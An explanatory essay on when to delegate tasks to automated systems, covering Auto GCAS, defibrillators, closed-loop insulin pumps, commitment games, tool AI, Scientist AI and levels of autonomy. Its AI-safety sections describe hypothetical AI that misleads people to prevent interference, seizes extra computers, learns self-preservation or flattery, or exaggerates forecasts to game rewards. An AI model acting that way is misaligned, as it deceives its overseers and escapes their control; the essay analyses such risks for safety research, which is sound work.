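t = (d − v²/2a) ÷ v

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If a wall is 55 metres ahead, the driver has (55 − 25) ÷ 20 = 1.5 seconds to start braking.

The F-16's designers also arrived at 1.5 seconds. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Inaction does not always mean that people cannot act, as the week of silence from Voyager 2's controllers showed, but a pilot that close to the ground is much less likely to have another reason for doing nothing.

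The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the mission. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a part it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. Its only manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity, which is similar to what pilots learn in training. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), it uses no machine learning.

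Pilots might not have used the system at all without this ranking, which looks odd for a safety device. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms.

Lockheed Martin helped to develop the system, and its page *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that a company executive gave the same totals, preceded by "at least", when announcing a contract to equip Israel's F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The system addresses the largest single danger to F-16 pilots, since three quarters of their deaths occur when undamaged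 aircraft crash into the ground.

These counts have no control group. An unconscious pilot a few seconds from the ground would almost certainly have crashed without the system, but a pilot who was only distracted might have looked up in time. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes. Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design goal based on past accidents, so it is not a measured success rate in service. They also warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more recklessly, which would offset part of the benefit.

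### A heart that cannot wait for an ambulance

An implantable defibrillator is a small device under the skin that monitors the heart. If the lower chambers beat too fast to pump blood properly, it delivers an electric shock to restore a normal rhythm. An ambulance crew can give a similar shock with a tool, the portable defibrillator, but the patient may have only minutes to live and the crew often arrives too late.

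Randomised trials have measured how much implantable defibrillators reduce deaths, which is stronger evidence than a count of rescues. *Cost-effectiveness of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators for primary prevention in heart failure* uses a pooled hazard ratio of 0.69 (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 0.87) from a meta-analysis of these trials. This means that at any given time patients with the device were dying at 69 percent of the rate of those without it. "Primary prevention" means that doctors implanted the devices in people at high risk who had not yet had a life-threatening rhythm, so nobody knew in advance who would need a shock.

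Most patients with an implanted defibrillator never receive a shock from it. Streitner, Herrmann and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Shocks on Mortality in Patients with Ischemic or Dilated Cardiomyopathy*, followed 561 patients for a median of about four years. The device gave 74 patients at least one appropriate shock and 51 patients at least one inappropriate shock, so at least 436 had none. As *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* explains, "appropriate" means only that a fast rhythm in the lower chambers met the criteria in the device's program. Some of those rhythms might have stopped by themselves. We can therefore estimate how many lives the devices saved from the death rates in the trials, but not from the number of appropriate shocks.

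Estimates of how often inappropriate shocks occur differ widely. The cost-effectiveness study assumes a rate of 0.9 percent a year. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* reports that such shocks affected about 10 percent of patients within one year in the PRAETORIAN trial and 13 percent within two years in the MADIT II trial. Differences between patients and between device settings probably explain part of the gap. Inappropriate shocks most often happen because the device mistakes another fast rhythm from the heart's upper chambers, such as atrial fibrillation, for the dangerous kind.

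The shocks are painful and frightening. Patients in MADIT II who had an inappropriate one were also about twice as likely to die, but the shock may not have been the reason. Kleemann and colleagues found that patients had a worse outlook after repeated shocks triggered by atrial fibrillation, but not after shocks caused by a faulty wire. If the shocks were the main cause, both groups should have had a worse outlook. The pooled trial result also counts deaths from every cause, so it already includes any that the shocks caused.

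A doctor can reduce needless shocks by programming the defibrillator to wait longer or to respond only to faster rhythms, but it may then respond too late to a real emergency. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same trade-off in other systems. The designers of lift doors accept many false alarms because a passenger can take the stairs, while the designers of Auto GCAS accept very few because an unnecessary pull-up interrupts a mission. There is reason to tolerate more false alarms from a defibrillator, because a missed emergency can be fatal and a needless shock usually is not. But a heart patient, unlike a pilot, cannot turn the system off after too many false alarms.

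### Insulin doses that change every few minutes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it as a drug. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over the years, and too much can make a person confused or unconscious within hours. The right dose depends on food, exercise, illness and earlier doses, and patients have to guess at much of this. A closed-loop system connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump, and a program uses the readings to keep adjusting the dose.

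Researchers usually judge these systems by the share of time that sensor glucose stays between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol per litre. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports a six-month trial that tested a closed loop against a pump and sensor that left dosing to the patient. *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy* describes a crossover trial, in which each participant used both treatments in turn, in adults who already managed their diabetes well. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* used the same design with people whose bodies make some insulin but respond poorly to it. *Fully closed-loop insulin delivery in inpatients receiving nutritional support* covered hospital patients and used a narrower target of 5.6 to 10.0 mmol per litre.

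| Participants | Design | Time in range, usual treatment | Time in range, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 people aged 14 or over, type 1 | Two groups | 59% | 71% |
| 29 adults with well-controlled type 1 | Crossover | 65.6% | 76.2% |
| 26 adults with type 2 | Crossover | 32.3% | 66.3% |
| 43 hospital patients | Two groups | 36.4% | 68.4% |

In the six-month trial, the closed-loop group started at 61 percent and gained ten percentage points, or about two and a half hours a day. The adults with type 2 diabetes gained about eight hours a day. The four groups ranged from 32 to 66 percent under their usual treatment and from 66 to 76 percent with a closed loop. The people whose glucose was worst controlled gained the most. This pattern is only suggestive because the trials differ in their patients, targets and usual treatments, but it is what one would expect if the machine makes up for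 something the people lack.

People sometimes have the expertise to act but lack current information and time. In the hospital trial, professionals managed the insulin of the comparison group, whose glucose was in range for little more than a third of the time. These nurses and doctors knew how insulin works, but they did not have a fresh reading every few minutes and the time to respond to each one, which is closer to the "updated knowledge" on Falcone and Castelfranchi's list. The gain among adults who already managed their diabetes well probably has a similar explanation, since even a skilled patient cannot respond to readings while asleep.

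These results share a weakness because the sensor that guides the pump also measures the outcome. If the sensor read wrongly, the pump would hold glucose at the wrong level and the trial would still record a success. A blood test called HbA1c, which reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months, is a separate check. In the type 2 trial, HbA1c was 7.3 percent after the closed-loop period and 8.7 percent after the usual treatment, so the improvement was real.

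### Delegation as commitment

The greenhouse owner with the £50 limit could turn the heater off by hand, but wants the limit to hold even after they stop wanting it. Nobody can guarantee that by willpower, so in this sense the owner depends strongly on a machine. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about the tricks people use against their own later wishes, such as putting the alarm clock out of reach of the bed.

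In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling also explained why the inability to keep to a decision weakens people in dealings with others. A buyer who calls £100 his final offer is hard to believe if the seller knows he would rather pay £110 than go home with nothing. The buyer can solve this by sending an agent with instructions to pay no more than £100, provided the agent cannot change the instructions and the seller knows this.

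A case with two firms puts numbers on the advantage. Firms A and B sell the same product, and the price exceeds the cost of making one unit by 1 minus their total output. If they make q_A and q_B, A's profit is

q_A × (1 − q_A − q_B)

and its best output, given B's, is (1 − q_B)/2. The same holds for B with the letters exchanged. When both choose freely, each output has to be the best reply to the other, which happens at 1/3 each. The price then exceeds the cost by 1/3, and each firm earns 1/9.

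Now suppose A's owner sets a machine to produce 1/2 whatever happens, and B's owner can see it. B's best reply is 1/4, the price exceeds the cost by 1/4, and A earns 1/8. A's owner could not get this result by promising to produce 1/2. Once B had settled on 1/4, A would do better to cut its output to 3/8 and earn 9/64, which is slightly more than 1/8. B's owner can work this out, so he would not believe the promise. The machine helps A because it keeps producing 1/2 even when cutting output would earn more.

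Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), examined what happens when both owners delegate. Their delegates were human managers whose pay depended partly on profit and partly on sales, but a machine with the same objective would choose the same outputs. Paying for sales has the same effect on a manager as a small bonus, s, on every unit. A's manager therefore maximises

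q_A × (1 + s_A − q_A − q_B)

and produces more than the owner would for any given output by B. Each owner chooses the bonus knowing how the rival's manager will respond to the extra output. In equilibrium both owners choose a bonus of 1/5, and both managers produce 2/5.

| Arrangement | A's output | B's output | Price minus unit cost | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose freely | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
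| Only A commits a machine | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Both use incentive contracts | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/25 | 2/25 |
| Both lock a machine at 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both owners use incentive contracts, each earns 2/25, or 0.08, compared with about 0.11 if neither had delegated. But neither owner gains by stopping alone, because an owner who dropped the bonus while the rival kept it would earn 16/225, or about 0.07. Customers benefit because they get more of the product at a lower price.

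The commitment has to be visible to B. If B did not know about A's machine and kept making 1/3, A would earn 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, less than it would without the machine. The commitment also has to be hard to revoke, because B would otherwise expect A to cut back to 3/8 as soon as that was more profitable. Pilots accepted Auto GCAS partly because they could turn it off, but the output machine would be worthless as a commitment if A could turn it off.

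The danger comes from the same property. If both owners lock their machines at 1/2 before either sees the other's, the price falls to the unit cost and neither can cut back. A change in the market does similar harm. Suppose demand drops, so that the price exceeds the unit cost by only 0.6 minus total output. Two firms free to adjust would each make 0.2 and earn 0.04. But A's machine keeps making 0.5, B responds by making 0.05, and A earns only 0.025. The greenhouse owner runs this risk too, because the £50 limit also holds on a night when £60 would save the crop.

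### Narrow goals, measurable triggers and short actions

Auto GCAS controls only clearance from the ground, the defibrillator only heart rhythm, and the closed-loop pump only glucose level. Each relies on an instrument that measures something closely related to its goal. Their actions are also short. The pull-up ends when the aircraft is clear of the ground, the shock takes a fraction of a second, and the pump can change its rate a few minutes later. The output machine also has a narrow goal, but it responds to no measurement and never stops, so a fall in demand hurts its owner.

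Keeping the machine's action short matters because it returns control to a person. In the Arizona dive, the student regained consciousness while the aircraft was recovering and pulled harder himself, according to Lockheed Martin. If he had stayed unconscious, Auto GCAS could have pulled the aircraft out of the next dive but could not have landed it. To fly him home, a system would have to choose an airfield, avoid other traffic and deal with bad weather. Auto GCAS's record of 12 rescued aircraft is not evidence that a machine could do all that.

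Without a measurable trigger, it is hard to say when a machine should take over. Imagine a system that takes control of an elderly man's bank account once he can no longer manage money, a point that no instrument can measure. If the system acts too late, a fraudster may empty the account, and if it acts too early, it takes the money away from someone who is competent. The man might protest whether or not he was competent, so his protests would not settle whether the system was right.

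A broad goal, such as doing what is best for an unconscious patient, raises a different problem because people disagree about what is best. Some would accept a high risk of severe disability for a chance of survival, and others would not. Being faster or more skilled than a doctor does not help a machine find out what the patient would choose.

People who lack the knowledge or skill to do a task may also be unable to check how it was done. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that a client with limited knowledge may ask for something useless, self-defeating or dangerous to the client's other goals. They think a truly helpful agent should then depart from its instructions, like the gardener who covered the plants when fuel ran low. But a client who doesn't understand the task may be unable to tell whether the departure was wise or a mistake.

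Falcone and Castelfranchi also say that open delegation requires the client to have some idea of how well the agent can plan, choose between plans and control its own performance. Beginners have the least basis for judging this. Falcone and Castelfranchi insist that people must keep some control and supervise artificial agents, but the users they expect to benefit most are often the least able to supervise them.

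Checking a machine's work is sometimes much easier than doing it. A patient who could never calculate a good insulin dose every few minutes can still prick a finger and read a glucose meter. In other cases, someone else can check the machine in advance. Few heart patients could assess the program that decides when to shock them, but randomised trials have tested such devices on many people with the same condition, and the results apply to later patients. Such evidence is harder to get for a request like "settle my father's estate", because the debts, the relatives and the father's wishes have not occurred in that combination before. An heir who knows no law may not find out for years whether the machine did it well.

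## The case for keeping to simple tools

An heir who knows no law could also settle the estate with tools. He could list the debts in a spreadsheet, look up the rules, ask a lawyer about anything he didn't understand, and sign every payment himself. The work might take months, but he would know whom he had paid, and he could stop as soon as a creditor complained.

People who prefer tools have four main reasons. A mistake made with a tool stops when the person stops using it. A device that only displays an answer doesn't need a goal to pursue in the world. Tools keep people necessary, and being needed gives people influence. And doing the work is sometimes part of what a person wants.

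### Small steps that a person can see and undo

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982. It describes programs in which people point at things on a screen, make small, reversible changes, and see each result within a tenth of a second. FilmFinder, one of his examples, displayed 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity. Someone looking for a short, recent drama could move sliders until only a few dots were left. Anyone who moved a slider too far saw the dots vanish at once and could move it back.

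In 1997 Shneiderman twice debated Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who built software agents that learn a user's interests and act while the user does something else. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), they disagreed about how much work people should hand over to software. Shneiderman wanted users to understand what they saw, predict what the program would do and take responsibility for the result.

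The advantage is easiest to see when a mistake repeats itself. Suppose a program pays ten invoices a day under a rule that it applies wrongly, and a manager reviews the account once a month. It can make 300 wrong payments before anyone looks. A clerk who approves each payment can stop at the first. But that depends on how often the clerk notices. If q is the share of wrong payments that the clerk catches, then for each one caught,

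(1 − q)/q

get through. With q at 0.9, one gets through for every nine caught. With q at 0.1, nine get through for each one caught, and the approval is little more than a formality. An heir who has misunderstood the law may approve every wrong payment with great care.

Shneiderman also thought that people who explore data themselves find things nobody would have told a machine to look for. His group plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders to show how long each had waited for a decision about treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and many had waited far longer. The chart also contained odd lines of dots, which the researchers first took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found that these cases came from one county, on one day, with one charge, possession of narcotics. The police had carried out drug raids, and the young people they arrested had all received treatment plans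 at the same time.

An accident at the second debate helped Shneiderman's case. Maes had suggested that his autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague used it to photograph the debate, not knowing that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. That was a poster behind the speakers, so almost all the pictures came out blurred. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera. The same thing happens with machines whose mistakes matter more than a ruined photograph, when someone delegates a task without knowing what the machine will treat as the target.

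Maes replied that nobody has time to direct everything. People had more and more to keep track of, the Web changed constantly, and many of its new users could not program a video recorder. Better controls would not solve this, she said, because she would not repair her own car engine even with a perfect interface for doing so. She tells a mechanic what she wants done and gives up control over the details. Her laboratory built an agent that could sell a second-hand CD in the same way. The owner might tell it to start at $12, go no lower than $9, and hold out on price until the end of two months.

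She also said that agents complement direct manipulation rather than replace it, and that users must be able to understand them and take back control. Shneiderman welcomed this and conceded that a program may adapt itself out of sight, as a car engine adjusts to the temperature, provided the driver can still predict what the car will do. Both accepted some automation, and they disagreed mostly about how much a program should do on its own initiative.

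Maes and Shneiderman also had different stakes in mind. Maes deliberately worked on tasks where errors do little harm, such as recommending a Web page that turns out to be dull. Shneiderman, asked about urgent decisions in medicine and in cockpits, said that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even when it could have helped. He said there was evidence of this from cockpits and nuclear control rooms. He added that in an emergency people can do only what they have rehearsed. That is a good reason to make machines predictable, but it does not always favour a tool, since the F-16 pilot who passed out had rehearsed the pull-up and still needed a machine to perform it.

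Someone in the audience asked what the visual displays offered a blind person. Shneiderman answered that blind users are often good at spatial tasks and can find their way through a rich space if the program lets them move up, down, left and right. A different design can therefore make a tool usable by more people. But it cannot help the greenhouse owner who is asleep or under anaesthetic, because someone must be awake to approve each step.

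### Calculating an action without carrying it out

Approval guards against a machine's mistakes. Another worry is that a very capable machine might pursue its goal in ways that harm people, and might mislead them to stop them interfering. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky argued that a tool need not have such a goal. He was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, and wrote the essay to explain why he would not recommend the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence. LessWrong, the forum where he published it, credits him with the term "tool AI".

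His example was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each on distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought that a far more intelligent system could work in the same way. In his account, a tool and an agent begin with the same calculation:

A* = the action A that gives the highest value of P, according to the data D

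Here P is whatever the user wants more of, such as speed of arrival. In the next instruction, an agent carries out the action A*, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and some alternatives that also score well. Programmers can leave out the execution if they can separate it from the calculation, and Karnofsky believed that they could do this with nearly all existing software. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong action first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, since neither of its instructions is to bring about a high P.

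Karnofsky had tried out the idea the year before in an exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). They discussed a two-line program that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and then prints the prediction. Tallinn worried that the calculation itself could do damage if the machine took over more computers to improve its answer. Karnofsky replied that the program would use only the data and hardware it had. In the 2012 essay he added that a tool could recommend collecting more data, explain why, and leave the decision to people.

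Tallinn also pointed out that anyone could connect a simple program that carried out the tool's answers, which would turn the pair into an agent. Even with a person in charge, Karnofsky agreed that such a tool would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. His proposal removes the danger of a machine with bad goals but not that of a person with bad goals. He considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He answered that programmers so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety research, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. That may be a fair criticism of the institute, but in making it he concedes that tool AI offers no protection against people who don't want to use it.

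A more modest version of the proposal is to build many narrow programs rather than a general agent. In *The Value Alignment Problem*, Bruiger (2021) favours software tools for particular tasks, with deliberate limits on their ability to improve themselves, an approach he attributes to Drexler. He writes that one agent that does everything is simpler to use, but its makers then have to align the whole of it with human values.

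Relying on tools, in Karnofsky's sense, also has a practical drawback because the user still has to act. A driver with a map still has to drive, so someone who is drunk, blind or asleep needs a taxi to get home, however good the map is.

### Scientist AI

Leaving out the execution step, so that a system only displays text, may not make it safe if it has learned to influence people through its answers. Many AI systems learn by imitating human writing and then from rewards for responses that people like. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this training can produce goals that no designer specified. Imitation may pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and rewards for approval may teach flattery.

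In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed a "non-agentic" alternative called Scientist AI, which predicts what will happen but does not choose its answers to influence events. LawZero, the non-profit developing it, takes from science the principle that one can understand the world without preferring any particular outcome.

The design has three stages. In the first, software rewrites the source material to separate what somebody claimed from what is true. Suppose a gardening website that sells tomato plants claims that tomatoes survive at −5 °C. The software records that the website made this claim on a certain date, and lists "Tomatoes survive at −5 °C" as a separate statement that may be true or false. The record is evidence about both the statement and websites that sell tomato plants. Treating a text as something to explain rather than imitate should make the system less likely to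 adopt its author's aims.

In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor estimates

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

which is the probability that statement y is true, given the circumstances x and the rewritten data D. It can answer at once, or it can draw on a second component, the Explainer, which suggests intermediate statements that bear on the question. A sketch of a proof, for instance, may justify more confidence in a mathematical conjecture than a first guess would.

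How the Predictor is trained matters as much as the data it learns from. Suppose a company trains a frost forecaster by rewarding it whenever few plants die. The forecaster may learn to exaggerate the risk of frost, because frightened gardeners light their stoves to protect their plants. If the company scores it only on how well it accounts for a fixed record of past weather, exaggerating does not improve its score. Bengio and colleagues require this second kind of training throughout, and call it consequence-invariant because what happens after people use a prediction never affects the training.

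The third stage decides what leaves the system. Ordinary program code, which people can inspect, puts questions to the Predictor and may propose actions. A guardrail then asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if the system acts, p, and if it holds back, p₀. It blocks the action when

ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] > α

where α is a limit that people set. This formula measures risk in relative terms. An action that raises the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 percent scores about 0.69, while one that raises it from 20 to 30 percent scores about 0.54. With α at 0.6, the guardrail blocks the first and allows the second. Comparing the action with holding back also makes sense when someone is absent, since doing nothing in a freezing greenhouse is itself harmful.

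LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2 July 2026) announced a formal safety case for the design. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They argue that a Predictor could help cause a disaster only by underestimating harm in many answers that fit together. As an illustration, if a disaster required 20 such answers, and each independently had a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong in the required direction, the chance of all 20 being wrong that way would be 1 in 10^20. A single cause that pushed all 20 answers the same way would make the disaster far more likely, so the proof depends on training that gives no systematic push towards harm.

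They acknowledge that the result does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who misuse a truthful Predictor. It also measures safety against what one could reasonably conclude from the data, so a hazard that the data do not reveal can get past the guardrail. For the first stage, which much of the argument depends on, they list requirements but have no finished algorithm.

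In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale. Since that work is still to come, the progress of 2026 is mainly theoretical, and the case for Scientist AI still rests on a design and a proof. Karnofsky's example, Google Maps, was already working when he cited it.

Scientist AI also differs from Karnofsky's design in that it can put a guardrail, rather than a person, between the calculation and the action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch while the Predictor forecasts the consequences. If the system then installs the patch without anyone's approval, the whole system is a self-acting machine, even though the component that judges the risk has no goal. This makes it more useful to people who are absent, but removes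 the protection of having a person approve each step.

### Being necessary as a source of influence

Aristotle reasoned that a master whose shuttles wove by themselves would need no slaves. The same reasoning can worry anyone who works for a living, because a master who needs servants has to keep them alive and, if they are free to leave, give them a reason to stay.

Alex Flint, who works on AI safety, has observed that every powerful system so far has been made up of people. An army consists of soldiers, a company of employees, and a state of officials who collect taxes from people with incomes. Whoever runs one of these has to pay, persuade or frighten many people, who can strike, leak documents or refuse to shoot. Tools leave this dependence in place because they do nothing until somebody uses them, so a general with 10,000 rifles still needs people to fire them.

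A self-acting machine can weaken workers' bargaining power even if they keep their skills and their jobs. Suppose a mill earns £100 a day with its weavers and nothing without them. A strike costs the owner £100 a day, so the weavers can bargain for a good share of it. If the owner installs looms that would earn £90 a day with nobody present, a strike costs only £10 a day, and the weavers lose nine tenths of their bargaining power.

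Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and participation to run. If AI gradually replaces that work, the institutions will depend less on people. Voting and buying may also become less effective, since people with little economic power find it harder to influence laws and public opinion. This can happen without any machine rebelling, if each firm or government replaces people where a machine is cheaper. Those that hold back may lose to competitors. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss of influence could become irreversible.

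Although they were not arguing for a return to hand looms, their reasoning gives people another motive for keeping to simple tools, one that applies even if every machine does exactly what its owner wants.

The best evidence against the argument that being needed gives people influence is Aristotle's own household, where slaves were necessary but had very little influence. Being needed helps people only if they can refuse to work without being beaten or starved, which depends on law, organisation and having somewhere else to go. Where those protections exist, people might keep their influence by other means, such as owning shares in the machines or having votes that do not depend on their jobs. It is hard to judge how much influence votes would give people without economic power, because no society has tried this with machines that do most of the work.

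Tools also make people unnecessary, though less completely than self-acting machines do. One crane operator can lift as much as a large gang of labourers, and the hand-driven spinning jenny let one worker spin a dozen or more threads at once. A rule that every machine must have an operator would keep some people necessary, but perhaps not many. A company could comply by hiring one person to press "approve" all day. That person would be easy to replace and have no bargaining power.

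The argument also concerns the combined effect of millions of people delegating. One greenhouse owner who refuses a thermostat does not preserve anyone's influence and may lose the crop. If the danger is real, it calls for laws or agreements about armies, large employers and governments. It is a poor reason for a person with diabetes to refuse a closed-loop insulin pump, because adjusting insulin overnight never gave anyone power.

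### When doing the work is part of the goal

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, an owner who relies on a machine to reach a goal also adopts the goal of not doing the job personally. For someone who gardens because they enjoy it, these two goals contradict each other. Even if a machine grew perfect tomatoes, it would not satisfy the owner's wish to grow them.

The social critic Ivan Illich built a theory of technology on such concerns. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he called a tool convivial if people can use it easily, as often or as seldom as they like, for purposes they choose themselves. He used "tool" broadly enough to include schools and road systems. He gave the telephone as an example of a convivial tool, because callers decide whom to call and what to say. He wrote that people need to obtain things, but above all they need the freedom to make things and shape them to their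 own taste. He objected most to technologies that take away the alternative, as when a city is built for cars and nobody can walk to work.

Shneiderman made a similar point about software when he said users want to feel that they, and not "some magical agent", did the job. A press release for CHI 97 (1997), the conference that hosted the second debate, summed up his side's position as the claim that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment, a claim researchers can test.

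In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 adults in the United States between April and July 2026. They wrote 45 scenarios across nine areas of life. Each participant judged one randomly chosen scenario from each area, which gave 2,601 judgements. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Answers ran from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

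| Area of life | Average answer | Wanted AI to do none | Wanted AI to do all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 2.06 | 16.0% | 15.0% |

People chose partial delegation in more than two thirds of the judgements, which does not fit a general preference for doing things oneself or for handing everything over.

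Wheeler and colleagues also asked how worried people would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could do the whole task. Those who worried more wanted slightly less automation. With other factors held constant, each step up the five-point scale of worry was associated with a fall of 0.077 in the answer to the main question, or about 0.3 points between the least and the most worried. The corresponding figure for trust in the AI agent was 0.473 a step, or about 1.9 points across the scale. On these numbers, people keep tasks for themselves much more because they distrust the machine than because they would miss the work.

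There are reasons to be cautious about that estimate. It is an average over all nine areas, and many of the scenarios were chores that few people would miss, such as processing reimbursements or tracking lost baggage. Loss of fulfilment could matter much more to a novelist than to someone looking for a lost suitcase, but the analysis did not test whether its effect varied by area. Participants were also judging imaginary services, and 62 percent had a positive view of AI. People who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, perhaps because experience reassured them or because those who never enjoyed the task were the first to hand it over.

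Participants who wanted at least some automation also described in their own words how the AI should work. In 66 percent of the 2,156 usable answers, they asked for help or collaboration, and in 48 percent they asked the AI to carry out the task. About a quarter of the answers included both requests. One participant wanted the AI to find times for an appointment but to ask before confirming one. Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and say that participants often favoured it. Yet only 8.8 percent of the answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or override. Participants were not prompted to mention such a right, so others may have taken it for granted, but the figure is weak support for the idea that most users want to approve each step.

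Maes also answered this argument. She accepted that someone who never repairs a car will never learn about cars, but said she wanted to learn about other things. Handing over dull tasks can leave people more time for the ones they care about, and only they can say which are which. Illich's test, that a tool should serve a purpose the user has chosen, need not rule out self-acting machines either. An automatic door, for example, may give a paralysed person more freedom than a door with a handle.

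The greenhouse owner who loves gardening can't do it from a hospital bed, whatever tools they own. A thermostat could keep the plants alive until the owner comes home, though it would not give the owner the pleasure of looking after them.

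## The case for adjusting how much is delegated

A person can decide how much to hand over for each part of a task, rather than choosing a tool or a self-acting machine for the whole job, and can change that decision while the work is under way. Engineers call this adjustable autonomy. Once home from hospital, for example, the owner who loves gardening could go back to watering and pruning by hand and still leave the heater on its thermostat overnight. Wheeler and colleagues' survey suggested that most people want something of the kind. It is difficult to say what "how much" measures, and who changes the setting while the owner is asleep.

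### Ten levels

Thomas Sheridan, who had tested remote hands with Ferrell, returned to the problem in 1978 with William Verplank in a study of underwater robots. They did not think anyone could yet build a robot that did such work alone, so they looked for ways to get some of the benefits of autonomy without full autonomy. One was supervisory control, in which a person gives tasks to machines and watches over them. Another was a scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, print the shortened version that later writers usually copy. Here it is applied to a greenhouse system that can heat the air, cover the plants or order fuel.

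| Level | What the system does when frost threatens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the owner decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the remedies |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the owner approves |
| 6 | Gives the owner a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports to the owner |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the owner asks |
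| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it selects the event for a report |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the owner |

Karnofsky's tool AI belongs somewhere between levels 2 and 4. For someone who may be absent, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because it determines what happens when a message goes unanswered. An owner who is awake gets a message and can prevent the heating at either level, so the two hardly differ. If the owner is asleep, the plants freeze at level 5, whereas the heater starts at level 6.

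The order of the other levels is less clear. Johnson and colleagues point out that whoever filters the options may have more power than whoever chooses among them. Suppose a level 3 system offers the owner a choice between heating and picking the fruit early, but leaves out the covers. That system has decided more than a level 7 system that can only switch on a heater.

Sheridan and Verplank had also limited their scale, in its title, to "a single elemental decisive step". Later writers applied it to whole vehicles and missions, and Sheridan said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken it.

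### Different settings for different parts of a task

Saving the tomatoes takes several kinds of work. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) rated automation separately for gathering and combining information, for choosing an action and for carrying it out. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) used four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. One system can automate all four to different degrees, and the owner can change the settings at bedtime.

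| Function | Work on a frosty night | Owner awake at home | Owner asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Read the thermometers | Automatic | Automatic |
| Analysing it | Estimate when the bed by the door will freeze | Automatic, and the owner also looks at the forecast | Automatic |
| Deciding | Choose between heating, covering and buying fuel | The system recommends and the owner chooses | The system chooses heating or covers, but wakes the owner before buying fuel |
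| Acting | Switch on the heater, draw the covers | The owner does it by hand | Automatic |

Parasuraman and colleagues judge such a design first by its effects on the people who work with it, such as changes in their workload, skills and understanding of what is happening. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. On both counts, reading a thermometer every minute is a good job for a machine. Buying fuel is a harder case because a mistake costs money.

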